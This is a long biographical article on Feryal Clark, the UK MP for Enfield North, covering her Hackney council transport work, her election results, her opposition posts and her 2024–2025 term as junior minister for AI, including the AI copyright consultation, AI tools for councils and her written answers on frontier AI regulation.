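# The political career of Feryal Clark, UK minister for AI from 2024 to 2025

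## From Hackney council to the opposition front bench, 2006 to 2024

Feryal Clark is a British Labour politician who has been the MP for Enfield North, on the northern edge of London, since December 2019. She was previously a councillor in the London borough of Hackney, where she became deputy mayor. She held a series of Labour opposition posts from 2021 and was the UK's junior minister for AI and digital government from July 2024 to September 2025.

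In *About Feryal*, Clark lists a degree in biomedical science, a master's in bioinformatics (which applies computing to biological data such as gene sequences) and six years of work in pathology in the National Health Service (NHS). She studied bioinformatics at the University of Exeter, according to the government's biography, *Feryal Clark MP*.

### Hackney, 2006 to 2019

Clark, who then went by the surname Demirci, became a councillor in the inner London borough of Hackney in 2006. She represented Brownswood ward until 2014, when she switched to Hoxton East and Shoreditch. In 2010 she joined the cabinet, the small group of councillors who run the borough's services under a directly elected mayor. Her parliamentary seat is in Enfield, a separate borough.

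Clark's cabinet job covered streets, traffic and green space, and its title changed over the years. She calls it the environment post and says she held it for six years. According to the Hackney Gazette's *Hackney Council has a new transport lead after cabinet reshuffle*, she was in charge of transport for nine years, from 2010 to 2019. For part of that time, her title was cabinet member for neighbourhoods, transport and parks, according to Hackney Council's *Mayor Glanville announces his Cabinet team*.

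After the local elections of May 2018, the mayor, Philip Glanville, added adult social care and public health to Clark's responsibilities and made her joint deputy mayor with fellow councillor Anntoinette Bramble. He said he did so because one person responsible for health, parks, transport and air quality could build on the borough's progress against air pollution, according to Hackney Citizen's *Councillor set for £6,000 pay rise as Deputy Mayor after cabinet reshuffle* (2018). A year later he gave responsibility for transport to a colleague, Jon Burke. Clark kept health, social care, leisure and parks until she left for Parliament.

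School Streets is the policy from those years with the clearest figures. Hackney closes the roads outside a school to most traffic at opening and closing times so that children can walk, cycle or scoot in. Clark says she led the development of the scheme. At the five pilot sites, introduced between 2017 and 2019, the number of children walking to school rose by up to 30% and the number cycling by up to 51%, according to Hackney Council's *13,000 children see School Streets retained*. These are the best results at any one school, and the council gave no average and no comparison with schools outside the scheme. Clark's successors added 30 more sites in autumn 2020 and later made them permanent. By November 2024 the programme was the largest in the UK, reaching 83% of Hackney's primary schools and more than 20,000 pupils, according to the government case study *Large School Streets programme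 with camera enforcement* (2024).

Clark's other main area of work was cycling. She told London Cyclist that she would rather close roads to motor traffic, while keeping them open to bicycles, than build segregated cycle lanes, and named Pitfield Street in Shoreditch as a candidate for closure. While she held the transport job, one in seven Hackney residents cycled to work, more than went by car and three and a half times the London average, according to Avrupa Times' *Hackney is capital's top cycling spot*. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the council, because the article gives no earlier figure for comparison.

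Closing roads also drew opposition. Parents at William Patten primary school in Stoke Newington argued through 2018 that a plan to close nearby roads would push traffic and pollution towards their children. Hackney Citizen's *Posts Tagged 'Feryal Demirci'* lists headlines about the dispute. In June Clark called a demonstration by the school's pupils a "publicity stunt", and campaigners called her response unpleasant. In July the council admitted that its traffic figures were wrong, and a new, unfinished analysis produced an estimate about the same as the campaigners'. Glanville credited Clark in 2019 with making the borough safer and greener, and said that other parts of the country were copying its School Streets and traffic schemes.

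Clark had meanwhile tried for a seat on the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor of London. She sought Labour's nomination for the City and East constituency but finished last of six, with 139 of 2,174 votes (6.4%), according to LabourList's *New London Assembly candidate selection results announced* (2015). Labour then placed her seventh on its London-wide list, as LabourList's *Labour announce full London AM candidates list* (2015) shows. Eleven of the Assembly's 25 members come from such lists, and those seats go mainly to parties that have won fewer constituencies than their share of the vote would suggest. Labour won nine constituencies in May 2016 and so gained only three list seats, according to London Elects' *Results 2016*. These went to the top three names on the list, so Clark was not elected.

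### Enfield North, 2019 and 2024

Clark first stood for Parliament in December 2019, in Enfield North. Labour had won the seat in 2017 with 58.0% of the vote, according to UK Parliament's *Enfield North (13 April 2010 - 30 May 2024) Elections*, but its MP, Joan Ryan, left the party early in 2019. Clark held the seat for Labour with a smaller share of the vote, on a night that the local reporter James Cracknell called bleak for the party nationally in *Labour retains three Enfield seats despite national losses*. She gave up her paid work in Hackney at once. She kept her council seat for a time without allowances, as she declared in the register of MPs' interests, and voters chose a new councillor in a by-election in May 2021.

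In July 2024 Clark won again, with a lower share of the vote but almost twice the majority. The figures below come from UK Parliament's *General election for the constituency of Enfield North on 12 December 2019* and *General election for the constituency of Enfield North on 4 July 2024*.

| | December 2019 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Clark (Labour) | 23,340 (51.8%) | 21,368 (49.1%) |
| Conservative | 16,848 (37.4%) | 8,632 (19.8%) |
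| Brexit Party (2019), Reform UK (2024) | 797 (1.8%) | 5,146 (11.8%) |
| Green | 1,115 (2.5%) | 3,713 (8.5%) |
| Liberal Democrat | 2,950 (6.5%) | 2,517 (5.8%) |
| Majority | 6,492 (14.4%) | 12,736 (29.3%) |
| Turnout | 66.0% | 55.2% |

Clark's majority, her lead over the runner-up, grew even though she received 1,972 fewer votes than in 2019, because the Conservative vote fell by 8,216.

The seat's boundaries had also changed between the two elections, so the raw totals are only a rough guide. Parliament's statisticians therefore compare the 2024 result with an estimate of how the new area would have voted in 2019. On that basis, Labour's share fell by 4.2 percentage points and the Conservatives' by 16.1, so Labour's lead widened by nearly 12 points. Reform UK gained 10.0 points and the Greens 6.1. Clark's majority grew despite the fall in Labour's share because the Conservative vote collapsed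 and the field was more divided.

### Opposition posts, 2020 to 2024

Clark gave her first speech in the Commons on 16 January 2020, in a debate on health and social care. From March 2020 to February 2021 she sat on the Environmental Audit Committee, where MPs examine the government's environmental record. She was also a parliamentary private secretary, an unpaid aide, to Labour's housing and local government team, according to the archived version of *About Feryal*. She then took up front-bench posts. The dates here come from UK Parliament, and the division of the health post comes from the government's biography.

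| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Opposition whip | 14 May 2021 to 4 December 2021 |
| Shadow minister for health and social care: primary care and patient safety until September 2023, then health | 4 December 2021 to 28 November 2023 |
| Shadow minister for crime reduction | 28 November 2023 to 30 May 2024 |

The government's biography lists Clark in the crime post until July 2024, but Parliament's record gives an end date of 30 May, when the Commons dissolved for the general election.

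Whips organise their party's votes and by custom seldom speak in debates. A shadow minister speaks for the opposition on one area of policy and questions the government minister responsible for it. In the health team, Clark covered access to family doctors and dentists, and the treatment of women. In the *2022 Speech on Access to GP Services*, she raised the case of a child in Sheffield who had waited 35 months to see an orthodontist, and blamed the NHS dental contract for discouraging dentists from taking such work. She also pressed the government to act on the Cumberlege review, a 2020 inquiry into the harm that two medicines and pelvic mesh implants had done to women and children. In *Cumberlege Review Debate*, her account of a debate on the review, she said she wanted to use the patient safety post to focus on inequalities in women's health, and complained that the minister had again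 made no commitments.

Labour was already making promises about AI in the NHS, but they came from Wes Streeting, the shadow health secretary. In a speech covered by the doctors' magazine Pulse (*Artificial intelligence will help solve NHS workforce crisis, say Labour*), he spoke of AI that could diagnose cancers "as accurately as the human eye" and so free up doctors' time.

The crime post was mostly about shops. Clark opened with a speech on 5 December 2023, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces in *Violence and Abuse towards the Retail Workforce Debate* (2023). She had worked in retail for about ten years from the age of 14, she told MPs, and did not remember it being so bad for staff. She cited an industry estimate of 850 incidents a day and set out Labour's plan:

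- 13,000 more neighbourhood police and community support officers
- a named officer for every high street
- an end to the practice of treating thefts under £200 as minor
- a separate criminal offence of assaulting a shop worker

Clark asked for the new offence again in January 2024. By April the Conservative government, which had voted the idea down that winter, had announced its own version of the offence. Clark called this a U-turn in an exchange recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024). James Cleverly, the home secretary, replied that Labour's clause had been "deficient in many ways" and that the government's would differ.

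The Conservative policing minister, Chris Philp, raised AI in the December debate. Speaking after Clark, he said that face-matching software had become good enough to identify people from blurred or partly hidden images, and that police forces had a target of doubling their searches with it that year. Clark had not mentioned the technology in her speech.

In early 2024, Clark sat for just over a week on the committee of MPs examining the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill. The bill loosened the rules on intelligence agencies holding large datasets about people where there is little expectation of privacy, for example because the data are already public or on sale, as Cleverly explained in Parallel Parliament's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [Lords]* (2024). But her briefs were health and crime, and Labour gave her no responsibility for technology policy before the election.

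### Ministers, written answers and AI policy in July 2024

British government ministers have three ranks. A secretary of state heads a department, sits in the cabinet and answers for the department's policy. Ministers of state rank second, and parliamentary under-secretaries of state, whom Clark joined on 9 July 2024, rank lowest. Her department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was responsible for AI policy from 2023 until a government reorganisation in July 2026. Its secretary of state was Peter Kyle. Patrick Vallance and Chris Bryant were ministers of state, and Margaret Jones, a member of the House of Lords, was the other under-secretary, according to T-VINE (2024), a magazine for Britain's Turkish-speaking communities. Junior ministers look after part of a department's work and speak for the whole government on it. They may disagree in private, but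 in public they support the government's agreed position or resign.

Much of what a junior minister puts on the record is in written answers. An MP or peer submits a question about a department's work or policy to its secretary of state. Officials usually draft the reply, and one of the department's ministers approves it for publication under that minister's name. For example, Parallel Parliament's *Feryal Clark* records that in November 2025 Clark asked the energy secretary about British-made parts for hydrogen projects and received an answer from Chris McDonald, an under-secretary. A written answer is therefore good evidence of the government's position on a given day but much weaker evidence of the minister's personal views.

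When Labour took office, the UK had no general law on AI. The Conservatives had left AI to the existing regulators of the fields where it was used, such as medicine or finance, and had put no rules on the models themselves. That approach is poorly suited to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because a single model can be used in every field at once. For those models, Rishi Sunak's government had relied on diplomacy and testing. In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union signed a declaration accepting that such systems could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. It had no legal power to demand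 access to a model or delay a release, so it depended on the companies' cooperation.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the voluntary Seoul commitments. They promised to publish the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Labour's election manifesto, published the following month, went further and pledged binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for the parliamentary session, repeated the aim in general terms, but the accompanying list of bills included no AI bill.

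## The work of the AI and digital government post, July 2024 to September 2025

Clark was under-secretary for AI and digital government from 9 July 2024 to 7 September 2025, according to UK Parliament. Her brief was much wider than that of her Conservative predecessor, Jonathan Berry, according to *Feryal Clark appointed Minister with responsibility for IP* (2024), a notice from CITMA, the professional body for trade mark attorneys. This was partly because Labour had moved the government's central technology teams from the Cabinet Office into DSIT. They included the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs shared online services such as the GOV.UK website, and the Incubator for AI (i.AI), which builds AI tools for the public sector.

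The division of work below comes mainly from the government's biography, *Feryal Clark MP*, and from UKAuthority, a news site about public-sector technology.

| Minister | Main responsibilities at DSIT |
|---|---|
| Peter Kyle | The whole department |
| Patrick Vallance | Science, research and innovation |
| Chris Bryant | Data protection, digital inclusion, telecoms and digital infrastructure, space |
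| Feryal Clark | AI regulation, AI ethics and transparency, AI opportunities, the AI Safety Institute, a review of large-scale computing, cyber security, digital public services, digital identity, the Intellectual Property Office |

Ministers also stood in for one another. Online safety was not among Clark's listed responsibilities, but on 19 November 2024 she asked a committee of MPs to approve an order on the disclosure of information, and opened by explaining the Online Safety Act (Clark, 2024, *Draft Communications Act 2003 (Disclosure of Information) Order 2024*). Junior ministers spend much of their week on business of this kind.

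Clark's and Bryant's responsibilities overlapped on copyright, including the dispute between AI companies and artists over training data. Clark oversaw the Intellectual Property Office, which advises ministers on copyright law, while Bryant held a second post at the culture department as minister for the creative industries. Kyle was senior to both.

### The copyright dispute

Developers train generative AI models on large collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. They wanted access to more high-quality material and a clear legal right to use it. Writers, musicians, publishers and picture agencies argued that copying their work without permission or payment was infringement, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *‘Good news’ as copyright and AI stand-off to end within months*.

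UK law already had a text and data mining exception, which let people copy protected works for computer analysis without a licence, but not for commercial use. The Conservatives had planned to extend it to commercial AI training but dropped the idea. They then tried to broker a voluntary code between the two sides and gave up in February 2024, according to *Copyright and Generative AI* by the law firm Wiggin. Labour inherited the dispute with no policy in place.

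Clark met the British Copyright Council, which represents rights holders, and other creative industry bodies on 17 September 2024. In a letter to her on 25 October, the British Copyright Council (2024) thanked her for the meeting and asked the government to:

- rule out any new copyright exception
- make developers seek permission before using protected works, and keep detailed records of what they used
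- require labels on AI-generated material
- apply UK copyright law to any AI service offered in the UK, wherever its developer was based or got the data

The council also rejected the European Union's approach, which lets companies mine works for commercial purposes unless the owner has opted out. It thought this created "unnecessary ambiguity and complexity" for both sides. Clark therefore had the rights holders' written objection to an opt-out almost two months before the government proposed one.

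That autumn Clark told the Times Tech Summit that the government was working to bring clarity to both industries by the end of the year. Wiggin understood her to expect the government to propose a solution by then, while Pinsent Masons understood that the dispute itself would be resolved, through either legislation or a change of policy. Gill Dennis, a copyright specialist at Pinsent Masons, called the timetable ambitious after so many months of failed negotiation.

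DSIT and the culture department launched a consultation on 17 December 2024. This met the deadline given in Wiggin's account of the speech but missed the one in Pinsent Masons' account. Bryant, not Clark, announced the consultation to the Commons. The two ministers wrote jointly to the Commons culture committee the same day, according to the committee's listing for *Letter from Sir Chris Bryant MP, Minister of State* (Bryant and Clark, 2025).

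The consultation offered four options, which DLA Piper (2026), also a law firm, summarises:

- leave the law as it was
- require a licence in every case
- allow data mining of any work, with no opt-out
- allow data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, with supporting rules on transparency

The government preferred the last option, under which developers could have copied works freely unless the owner had reserved the rights. Owners who had reserved their rights could have charged for a licence. In his statement, Bryant (2024) acknowledged that the plan would work only if someone could build a practical technical system for reserving rights.

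Critics objected that the proposal would have allowed copying by default unless creators objected. They believed existing law required companies to ask first. Elton John and Paul McCartney were among the opponents, according to *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), an interview with the Conservative chair of the culture committee by ALCS, which collects royalties for writers.

Kyle answered the critics in the Commons on 13 January 2025, when he presented the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations for expanding the use and development of AI in Britain (Kyle, 2025). One recommendation was to make the UK's data mining rules at least as competitive as the EU's. Dinenage said that accepting it before the consultation had closed made "a nonsense of that consultation". Kyle replied that the government was open-minded and would not choose between two successful industries. John Whittingdale,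 a Conservative, thought the existing law was clear, but Kyle said that if it were, there would not be so many court cases about it.

The consultation closed on 25 February 2025 with more than 11,500 responses, according to *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update*, a later report by Kyle's successor, Kendall (2025). Just 3% of respondents backed the government's preferred option, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). The figure shows how little support the plan had among the people who cared most about it, but it does not measure public opinion, because people whose livelihoods are at stake are more likely to respond to a consultation.

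The dispute then moved to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which went back and forth between the Commons and the Lords over copyright. To get the bill passed, the government agreed to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a wider report by 18 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026).

Clark had left the department by the time the UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the report and a statement on the same day, ministers abandoned their preference for the opt-out and did not replace it. They cited thin evidence and the different directions other countries were taking, according to DLA Piper, and there is now no proposal for an exception for AI training. Hogan Lovells' *AI and copyright* lists the areas the government chose for further work: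 digital replicas (imitations of real people's voices and appearance), labels on AI content, creators' control over their work, and support for independent creators.

Progress has been slow since. The government had planned a consultation on digital replicas for summer 2026, but in a letter of 13 October 2026 Dinenage was still asking when it would start (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, which that summer's reorganisation of departments had left unclear. In August the government had told supporters of a petition for compulsory disclosure of training data that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a review (Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*).

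The courts may settle part of the copyright question first. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the developer Stability AI over its image generator and lost in the High Court in 2025. It took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal will not answer every question about AI and UK copyright, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

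### Cyber security

The British Copyright Council's letter is unusual because it shows Clark working on a policy with the people it affected. Most surviving records of her other responsibilities are departmental announcements, which are weaker evidence because press officers commonly draft the quotations in them for a minister to approve. A quotation shows that the subject belonged to Clark's brief and that she was ready to defend the policy in public, but not whether she proposed the policy, changed it or secured its funding. Establishing that would require the advice officials gave her and her replies, or testimony from people who were present.

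Clark did not even announce the code of practice for the cyber security of AI. The Conservative government had opened a call for views on a draft in May 2024, two months before she took office, and it ran until August. Kyle (2025), in *The Government response to the Call for Views on the cyber security*, described the 123 responses as overwhelmingly supportive. Kyle published the final code at the end of January 2025 and reported it to Parliament on 3 February without mentioning Clark, although cyber security was in her brief.

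The code sets basic security requirements for AI models and systems throughout their life, and comes with a guide meant especially for smaller organisations. It is voluntary. Kyle wanted it to become the basis of a global standard, but he gave no target for how many organisations should adopt it, so there is no measure in his statement by which to judge it. (Kyle also used the statement to repeat the promise of an AI bill.)

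Clark was more visible in June 2025, when the department announced the Cyber Growth Action Plan and up to £16 million for the cyber security industry. The money and the plan were separate things, as the UK government's *New plans to supercharge UK cyber sector* makes clear. Two existing programmes were to share the money:

- CyberASAP, which helps academics turn research into companies, would get up to £10 million over four years. It had already supported 34 new companies, and the government wanted 25 more by 2030.
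- Cyber Runway, which supports start-ups and other small firms, would get up to £6 million.

At that point the plan had only been commissioned. Researchers at the University of Bristol and Imperial College London were to study the industry, which had annual revenue of £13.2 billion, and recommend how the government could help it grow. Clark, quoted as cyber security minister, said the investment showed "we're serious" about leading the world in the field.

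The finished report reached Parliament on 19 September 2025, twelve days after Clark left office. According to Wilson, in *Imperial and Bristol release UK Cyber Growth Action Plan to strengthen sector*, it drew on consultations with nearly 100 experts and made nine recommendations, including clearer roles for the different parts of government. Wilson describes the report as independent and says the secretary of state commissioned it, so Clark's known part is the launch. It is too early to judge the spending because the target for new companies runs to 2030.

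### AI tools for councils

Clark's work with local councils produced more evidence of results. In May 2025 the department announced that 25 councils were trying "Humphrey", a package of AI tools that i.AI had built for civil servants. The trial covered one tool in the package, Minute, which transcribes meetings and drafts notes. In the UK government's *AI experiments see “Humphrey” help townhalls cut costs and improve services*, Clark said that councils had too long been "left to fend for themselves" with new technology. She also said that Humphrey would help them speed up planning decisions and build 1.5 million homes, an ambitious claim for a note-taking tool.

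The announcement's main figure, an hour of administration saved for every hour-long meeting, came from early tests among officials in central government, not from councils. In June the department was asked in a parliamentary question to publish its quality assurance data from the trial. Clark (2025), in *Local Government*, replied that the trial would end in July and that the department would then publish a summary of the findings, but she did not commit to publishing the data.

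The Local Government Association, which represents councils and helped to run the trial, later gave a fuller account in *Community led innovation in local government*. i.AI had chosen the 25 councils from 52 applicants, and 22 of them tested Minute with more than 400 users. Some users said it halved the time they spent on notes. One council estimated that it cut the time spent recapping some kinds of meeting by up to 90%. Minute cost about 50p per meeting and less than £3 per user per month to run, and councils gave it an average of 8.5 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it.

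The numbers are encouraging, but users estimated the time savings themselves, and the councils had volunteered. The LGA also found that the main obstacle often lay outside the software. Only 14% of councils finished their internal checks, such as those on data protection, in under two weeks, and 41% took more than a month. Nearly two-thirds rated their staff's digital skills as at least a moderate barrier.

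Minute outlasted the trial and Clark's time in office. The housing and local government ministry (MHCLG) is turning it into a service called Local Transcribe, starting with council housing officers, according to its *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026). The ministry planned an early version for a few councils in late 2026 and about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year. It intends to record how long officers spend on case notes before they start using the tool, so that it can measure the time saved properly.

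In *Weekly Update*, a message to constituents after she left office, Clark called "establishing the Local Government Digital and AI Unit" her personal highlight. There was a case for such a unit because councils were spending £5 billion a year on technology but had half the digital specialists they needed, and each of the 320 authorities negotiated its own contracts, often for the same products.

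What became of the unit is less clear. Between January and April 2025, GDS consulted more than 300 people who work on digital services in councils. On 14 July, Clark told Parliament that GDS "is establishing a programme of collaboration" with local government as a result, but did not name a unit (*Public Sector*, 2025). On 22 November, eleven weeks after she left the post, the digital government minister Ian Murray launched a unit called GDS Local (UK government, *People across UK to benefit from easier access to local services*, 2025). It had much the same purpose and grew out of the same consultation.

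GDS Local is probably Clark's unit under another name. But the launch announcement mentions neither Clark nor the earlier name, and MHCLG has since set up its own team to help councils with AI (MHCLG, *Introducing Local AI*, 2026). If GDS Local is Clark's unit, she prepared it and her successor opened it.

By April 2026, GDS Local had published a model of the technology a council needs, held five workshops and tested waste collection data in the GOV.UK app, according to GDS (2026). We cannot yet tell from this preparatory work whether residents get better services or councils pay less for their software.

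### Who led the AI Opportunities Action Plan?

When Clark left, the trade publication Government Transformation credited her with leading both the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Blueprint for Modern Digital Government (*DSIT overhauls ministerial team with new digital-focused appointments*). She did not lead the writing of the Action Plan, and there is no proof that she led the rest of the work on it.

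Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the plan. Kyle told the Commons that he had asked Clifford to prepare it in July 2024. When the Conservative spokesman, Alan Mak, mocked its jargon, Kyle replied, "I did not author it," and said he had looked at the recommendations and "said yes". Clark had named Clifford as the plan's lead reviewer in a written answer of 9 September 2024, which also stated that he was unpaid (Clark, 2024, in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*).

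Kyle commissioned the plan, accepted all 50 recommendations and presented it to MPs. His commitments that day included a twentyfold increase in publicly owned computing power for AI by 2030 and special zones for building data centres. Clark's responsibilities included "AI opportunities", so she may well have worked with Clifford during the review or overseen some of what followed. In her farewell message, she said "we" had published the plan and started to carry it out through a roadmap for computing power, but she did not claim to have led either effort.

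Government Transformation also wrongly said in the same article that Bryant was responsible for investment. His work at DSIT was on data protection, telecoms and space. The article's claim that Clark oversaw the Blueprint is more plausible, though it gives no detail of what she did. The Blueprint, published on 21 January 2025, set out how government should modernise its online services, and Clark's brief included both digital public services and the new digital centre of government.

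## What Clark said about AI risk and regulation

Most of Clark's recorded statements about AI risk are in written answers, most of them about the AI bill that Labour had promised in its manifesto. These answers give the government's position, so Clark's own emphasis is clearer in a committee hearing, two interviews and a newspaper column.

### Written answers

Kyle set out the plan for the bill on 26 July 2024, in a statement on UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024) page. The bill would apply only to the few companies developing the most powerful models and would create no new rules for people who use AI. It would also put the AI Safety Institute on a "statutory footing", meaning an Act of Parliament would define the institute's role. Kyle said a consultation would follow "shortly".

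Clark repeated these promises in the autumn. In an answer of 14 October, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she promised binding regulation and a statutory footing for the institute. In another answer that day, she said only that the bill would "strengthen the role" of the institute. Hersey (2024), in *UK consultation on AI legislation will kick off ‘shortly,’ minister says*, thought the government appeared to be stepping back from the statutory footing, but Clark promised it again in an answer of 17 October. Small differences between answers written days apart are weak evidence of a change in policy, so it is safer to compare the wording over months.

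On 15 January 2025, Clark answered an MP's question about whether the government would legislate on AI safety and the responsible development and use of AI. In her reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she promised "new, binding requirements" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The proposals would build on the companies' voluntary commitments at the Bletchley and Seoul summits and put the institute on a "permanent footing". A permanent footing is a weaker commitment than a statutory one, since a department can keep a body going indefinitely without a law. But Kyle had used both words for the same plan in July, so Clark may also have meant a statutory footing.

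This seems to be the last answer in which Clark called the requirements binding. The next day she wrote of "targeted requirements", and by 3 February she was describing "legislative proposals" that would be "highly targeted". The new wording did not rule anything out, since any law binds the people it covers, but it made it harder to tell what companies would have to do.

In March, Clark answered three questions about what new rules might contain. The first two, which she answered on 7 and 28 March, were about copying the EU's AI Act and about transparency and public accountability. Both times, she said that the government's measures would be targeted. The third was whether the department had considered giving the institute regulatory powers, possibly including oversight of frontier models, safety testing and enforcement. Clark replied on 31 March that the government had an "ambition" to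 legislate, was still refining its proposals, would consult "in due course" and was committed to "supporting and growing" the institute. She did not mention powers. The consultation had earlier been expected "shortly", but "in due course" did not commit the government to any date.

On 12 June, when asked about the merits of setting up a regulator for AI, Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use, each in its own field, as they had under the Conservatives. She said the government was developing legislation for the most advanced systems. She had drawn the same distinction in January, and it was the part of her answers that changed least. It in effect rejected a single AI regulator, although she did not say so outright.

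Clark gave much the same reply on 25 June to a question about standards for testing "non-deterministic" AI, which can produce different outputs from the same input. In the Commons that day, an MP asked when the legislative proposals would arrive. Bryant replied that the government would introduce them as soon as it had them, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Until there was a law, the government relied on the Seoul commitments. When an MP asked what it was doing to make sure that companies kept them, Clark replied on 7 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She said the institute was talking to all the major developers about their safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. She named no penalty for breaking the commitments, and the government had none to impose because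 they were voluntary.

### The question of mandatory testing

On 30 June 2025, an MP asked the department whether it would "establish mandatory pre-deployment testing requirements for AI companies". Under such requirements, developers would have to get their models tested before release. The institute was already testing models, but only with the companies' cooperation.

In her reply of 8 July, Clark said the government "will bring forward AI legislation" and deliver on its manifesto commitment because the most advanced systems bring "new and amplified risks" as well as huge opportunities. This wording was firmer than the "ambition" expressed in March. She also described the institute's testing and research.

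Neither part says whether testing would become compulsory. The manifesto promised binding regulation but did not say what companies would have to do. A bill could have kept that promise by, for example, making developers publish safety information while leaving testing voluntary. Clark described the tests the institute already ran, but did not say whether a company could refuse one or what would happen if a model did badly.

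Kyle had given two hints about the bill, but neither clearly pointed to compulsory tests. He had once said that the government would legislate to make frontier labs release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025), an article by the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney. A duty to disclose results is different from a duty to pass a test before release. In February 2025, he said that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access" (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). A test that could stop a release would be such a barrier, though Kyle was describing the existing tests and not the bill.

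Clark may have avoided a yes or no because the government had not yet published its proposals, and either answer would have announced part of the bill before the consultation opened. Her reply is so poor evidence either way. It shows that on 8 July 2025 the government still promised a law but would not say publicly whether that law would require testing.

### A stock paragraph

Ten days later, Clark answered two more questions about regulation. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), one MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Another asked about the merits of regulating AI at the point of use and at the point of development. Clark gave both MPs the same paragraph, in which she called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use and that departments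 were helping them to do so.

This did not answer the question about statutory powers, since it mentioned neither the institute nor its powers. Clark's reply to the other question only partly answered it, covering use but not development. The paragraph better suited the question she had answered with it four days earlier, on 14 July, about how regulators had helped AI innovation. She used it again, one word shorter, in an answer about an independent AI regulator on 1 September, six days before she left office.

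Olney complained that she had received part of the same text when she asked for the date of the consultation. The repetition is the best evidence that these answers came from a departmental template, and a good reason not to treat them as evidence of Clark's personal priorities.

Although the paragraph doesn't mention the bill, the government had apparently not dropped it. On 21 July, its spokesperson told the Lords that a consultation was still coming, and in August Clark said that the department was working on legislation.

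Her answer of 24 July was less formulaic. An MP had asked what the government was doing to raise awareness of the potential risks of AI. Clark replied that the government was "hugely optimistic" about AI but that advanced systems "could lead to serious security risks". She pointed to the institute and to two government documents published in June, the National Security Strategy and the Chronic Risks Analysis. She said the Chronic Risks Analysis warned that AI could advance faster than safety measures, that people could misuse it, and that it could disrupt society and the economy. This is the broadest description of AI risk in her answers, but it is a thin reply about public awareness because few members of the public read government risk assessments.

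### What Clark said in person

Clark first appeared before a select committee as a minister on 10 December 2024. The hearing, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Scaling up* (2024), was about helping AI and creative technology companies grow. The chair, Tina Stowell, asked when the consultation on AI regulation would come out. Clark said the government had been discussing the plans with companies and civil society groups at round tables, but that she could not give a date.

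Stowell then asked what the government would do differently from its predecessors. Clark said Britain had spent several years "honing just the safety aspects of AI" and possibly too little time on the opportunities. She called the new emphasis a "step change", but said the government still had to take safety into account.

Another member, Dido Harding, asked about the Conservatives' plan for a central team to give expert support to all the regulators dealing with AI. The team mattered because regulating AI at the point of use works only if each regulator understands the technology. Clark said she was not aware of the team and offered to write to the committee. She pointed instead to the new Regulatory Innovation Office, which would help businesses find out which rules applied to them and bring new technology to market faster. That is different from helping regulators understand AI, although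 Clark said the office would also improve their capacity.

Clark repeated her complaint about the Conservatives more sharply in March 2025, in UKTN's *UK AI minister blasts Tories for tech fear mongering*. She said they had spent "far too much time talking about doomsday scenarios", so newspaper front pages carried the "scariest stuff" and too little about how people were using AI. She gave them credit for founding the AI Safety Institute but said, in the reporter's paraphrase, that they had highlighted only hypothetical outcomes involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

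Interviews like this come closer to a minister's personal view than written answers do, because ministers choose many of the words themselves and have to respond to follow-up questions. They still prepare with press officers and have to defend the government's policy. Clark also made the same point twice, three months apart and in different words. But Kyle had told the Munich Security Conference in February that the UK rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", so Clark may have been putting a departmental message into her own words.

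In August 2025, Clark discussed regulation and jobs at more length in *There is a Real Opportunity Now*, an interview for Entrepreneur UK (Cullen, 2025). She said the government was developing legislation to "prepare the UK for AI security risks" and wanted it to encourage innovation and investment too. She also praised the existing regulators and said the country was "in a good place when it comes to regulation". The two statements are compatible if, as her written answers had said, the regulators handle ordinary uses of AI and the new law covers the most advanced models.

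Clark was optimistic about jobs. She said disruption "doesn't necessarily have to mean negative change" and that people should see AI as support for workers, not as a replacement. Her example was a social worker who spends three or four hours typing up notes and could dictate them to an AI tool instead. This benefit is plausible and resembles what councils reported from the Minute trial, but the example shows only that AI can take over a tedious part of one job. She offered no evidence about total employment, or about what would happen to people whose main work was a task AI could do.

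Clark made her shortest statement on the subject to her constituents, in *This is only the beginning*, a column she wrote before leaving office and the Enfield Dispatch published in September 2025. She acknowledged that many people found AI daunting, and wrote that the country had to use the technology and "make it accessible and safe for everyone", but she did not say how.

### Kyle and the AI Security Institute

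Kyle also stressed AI's benefits, but he was much more specific than Clark about its dangers. In his Munich speech of 14 February 2025, he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He reported the change to Parliament in a statement ten days later (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

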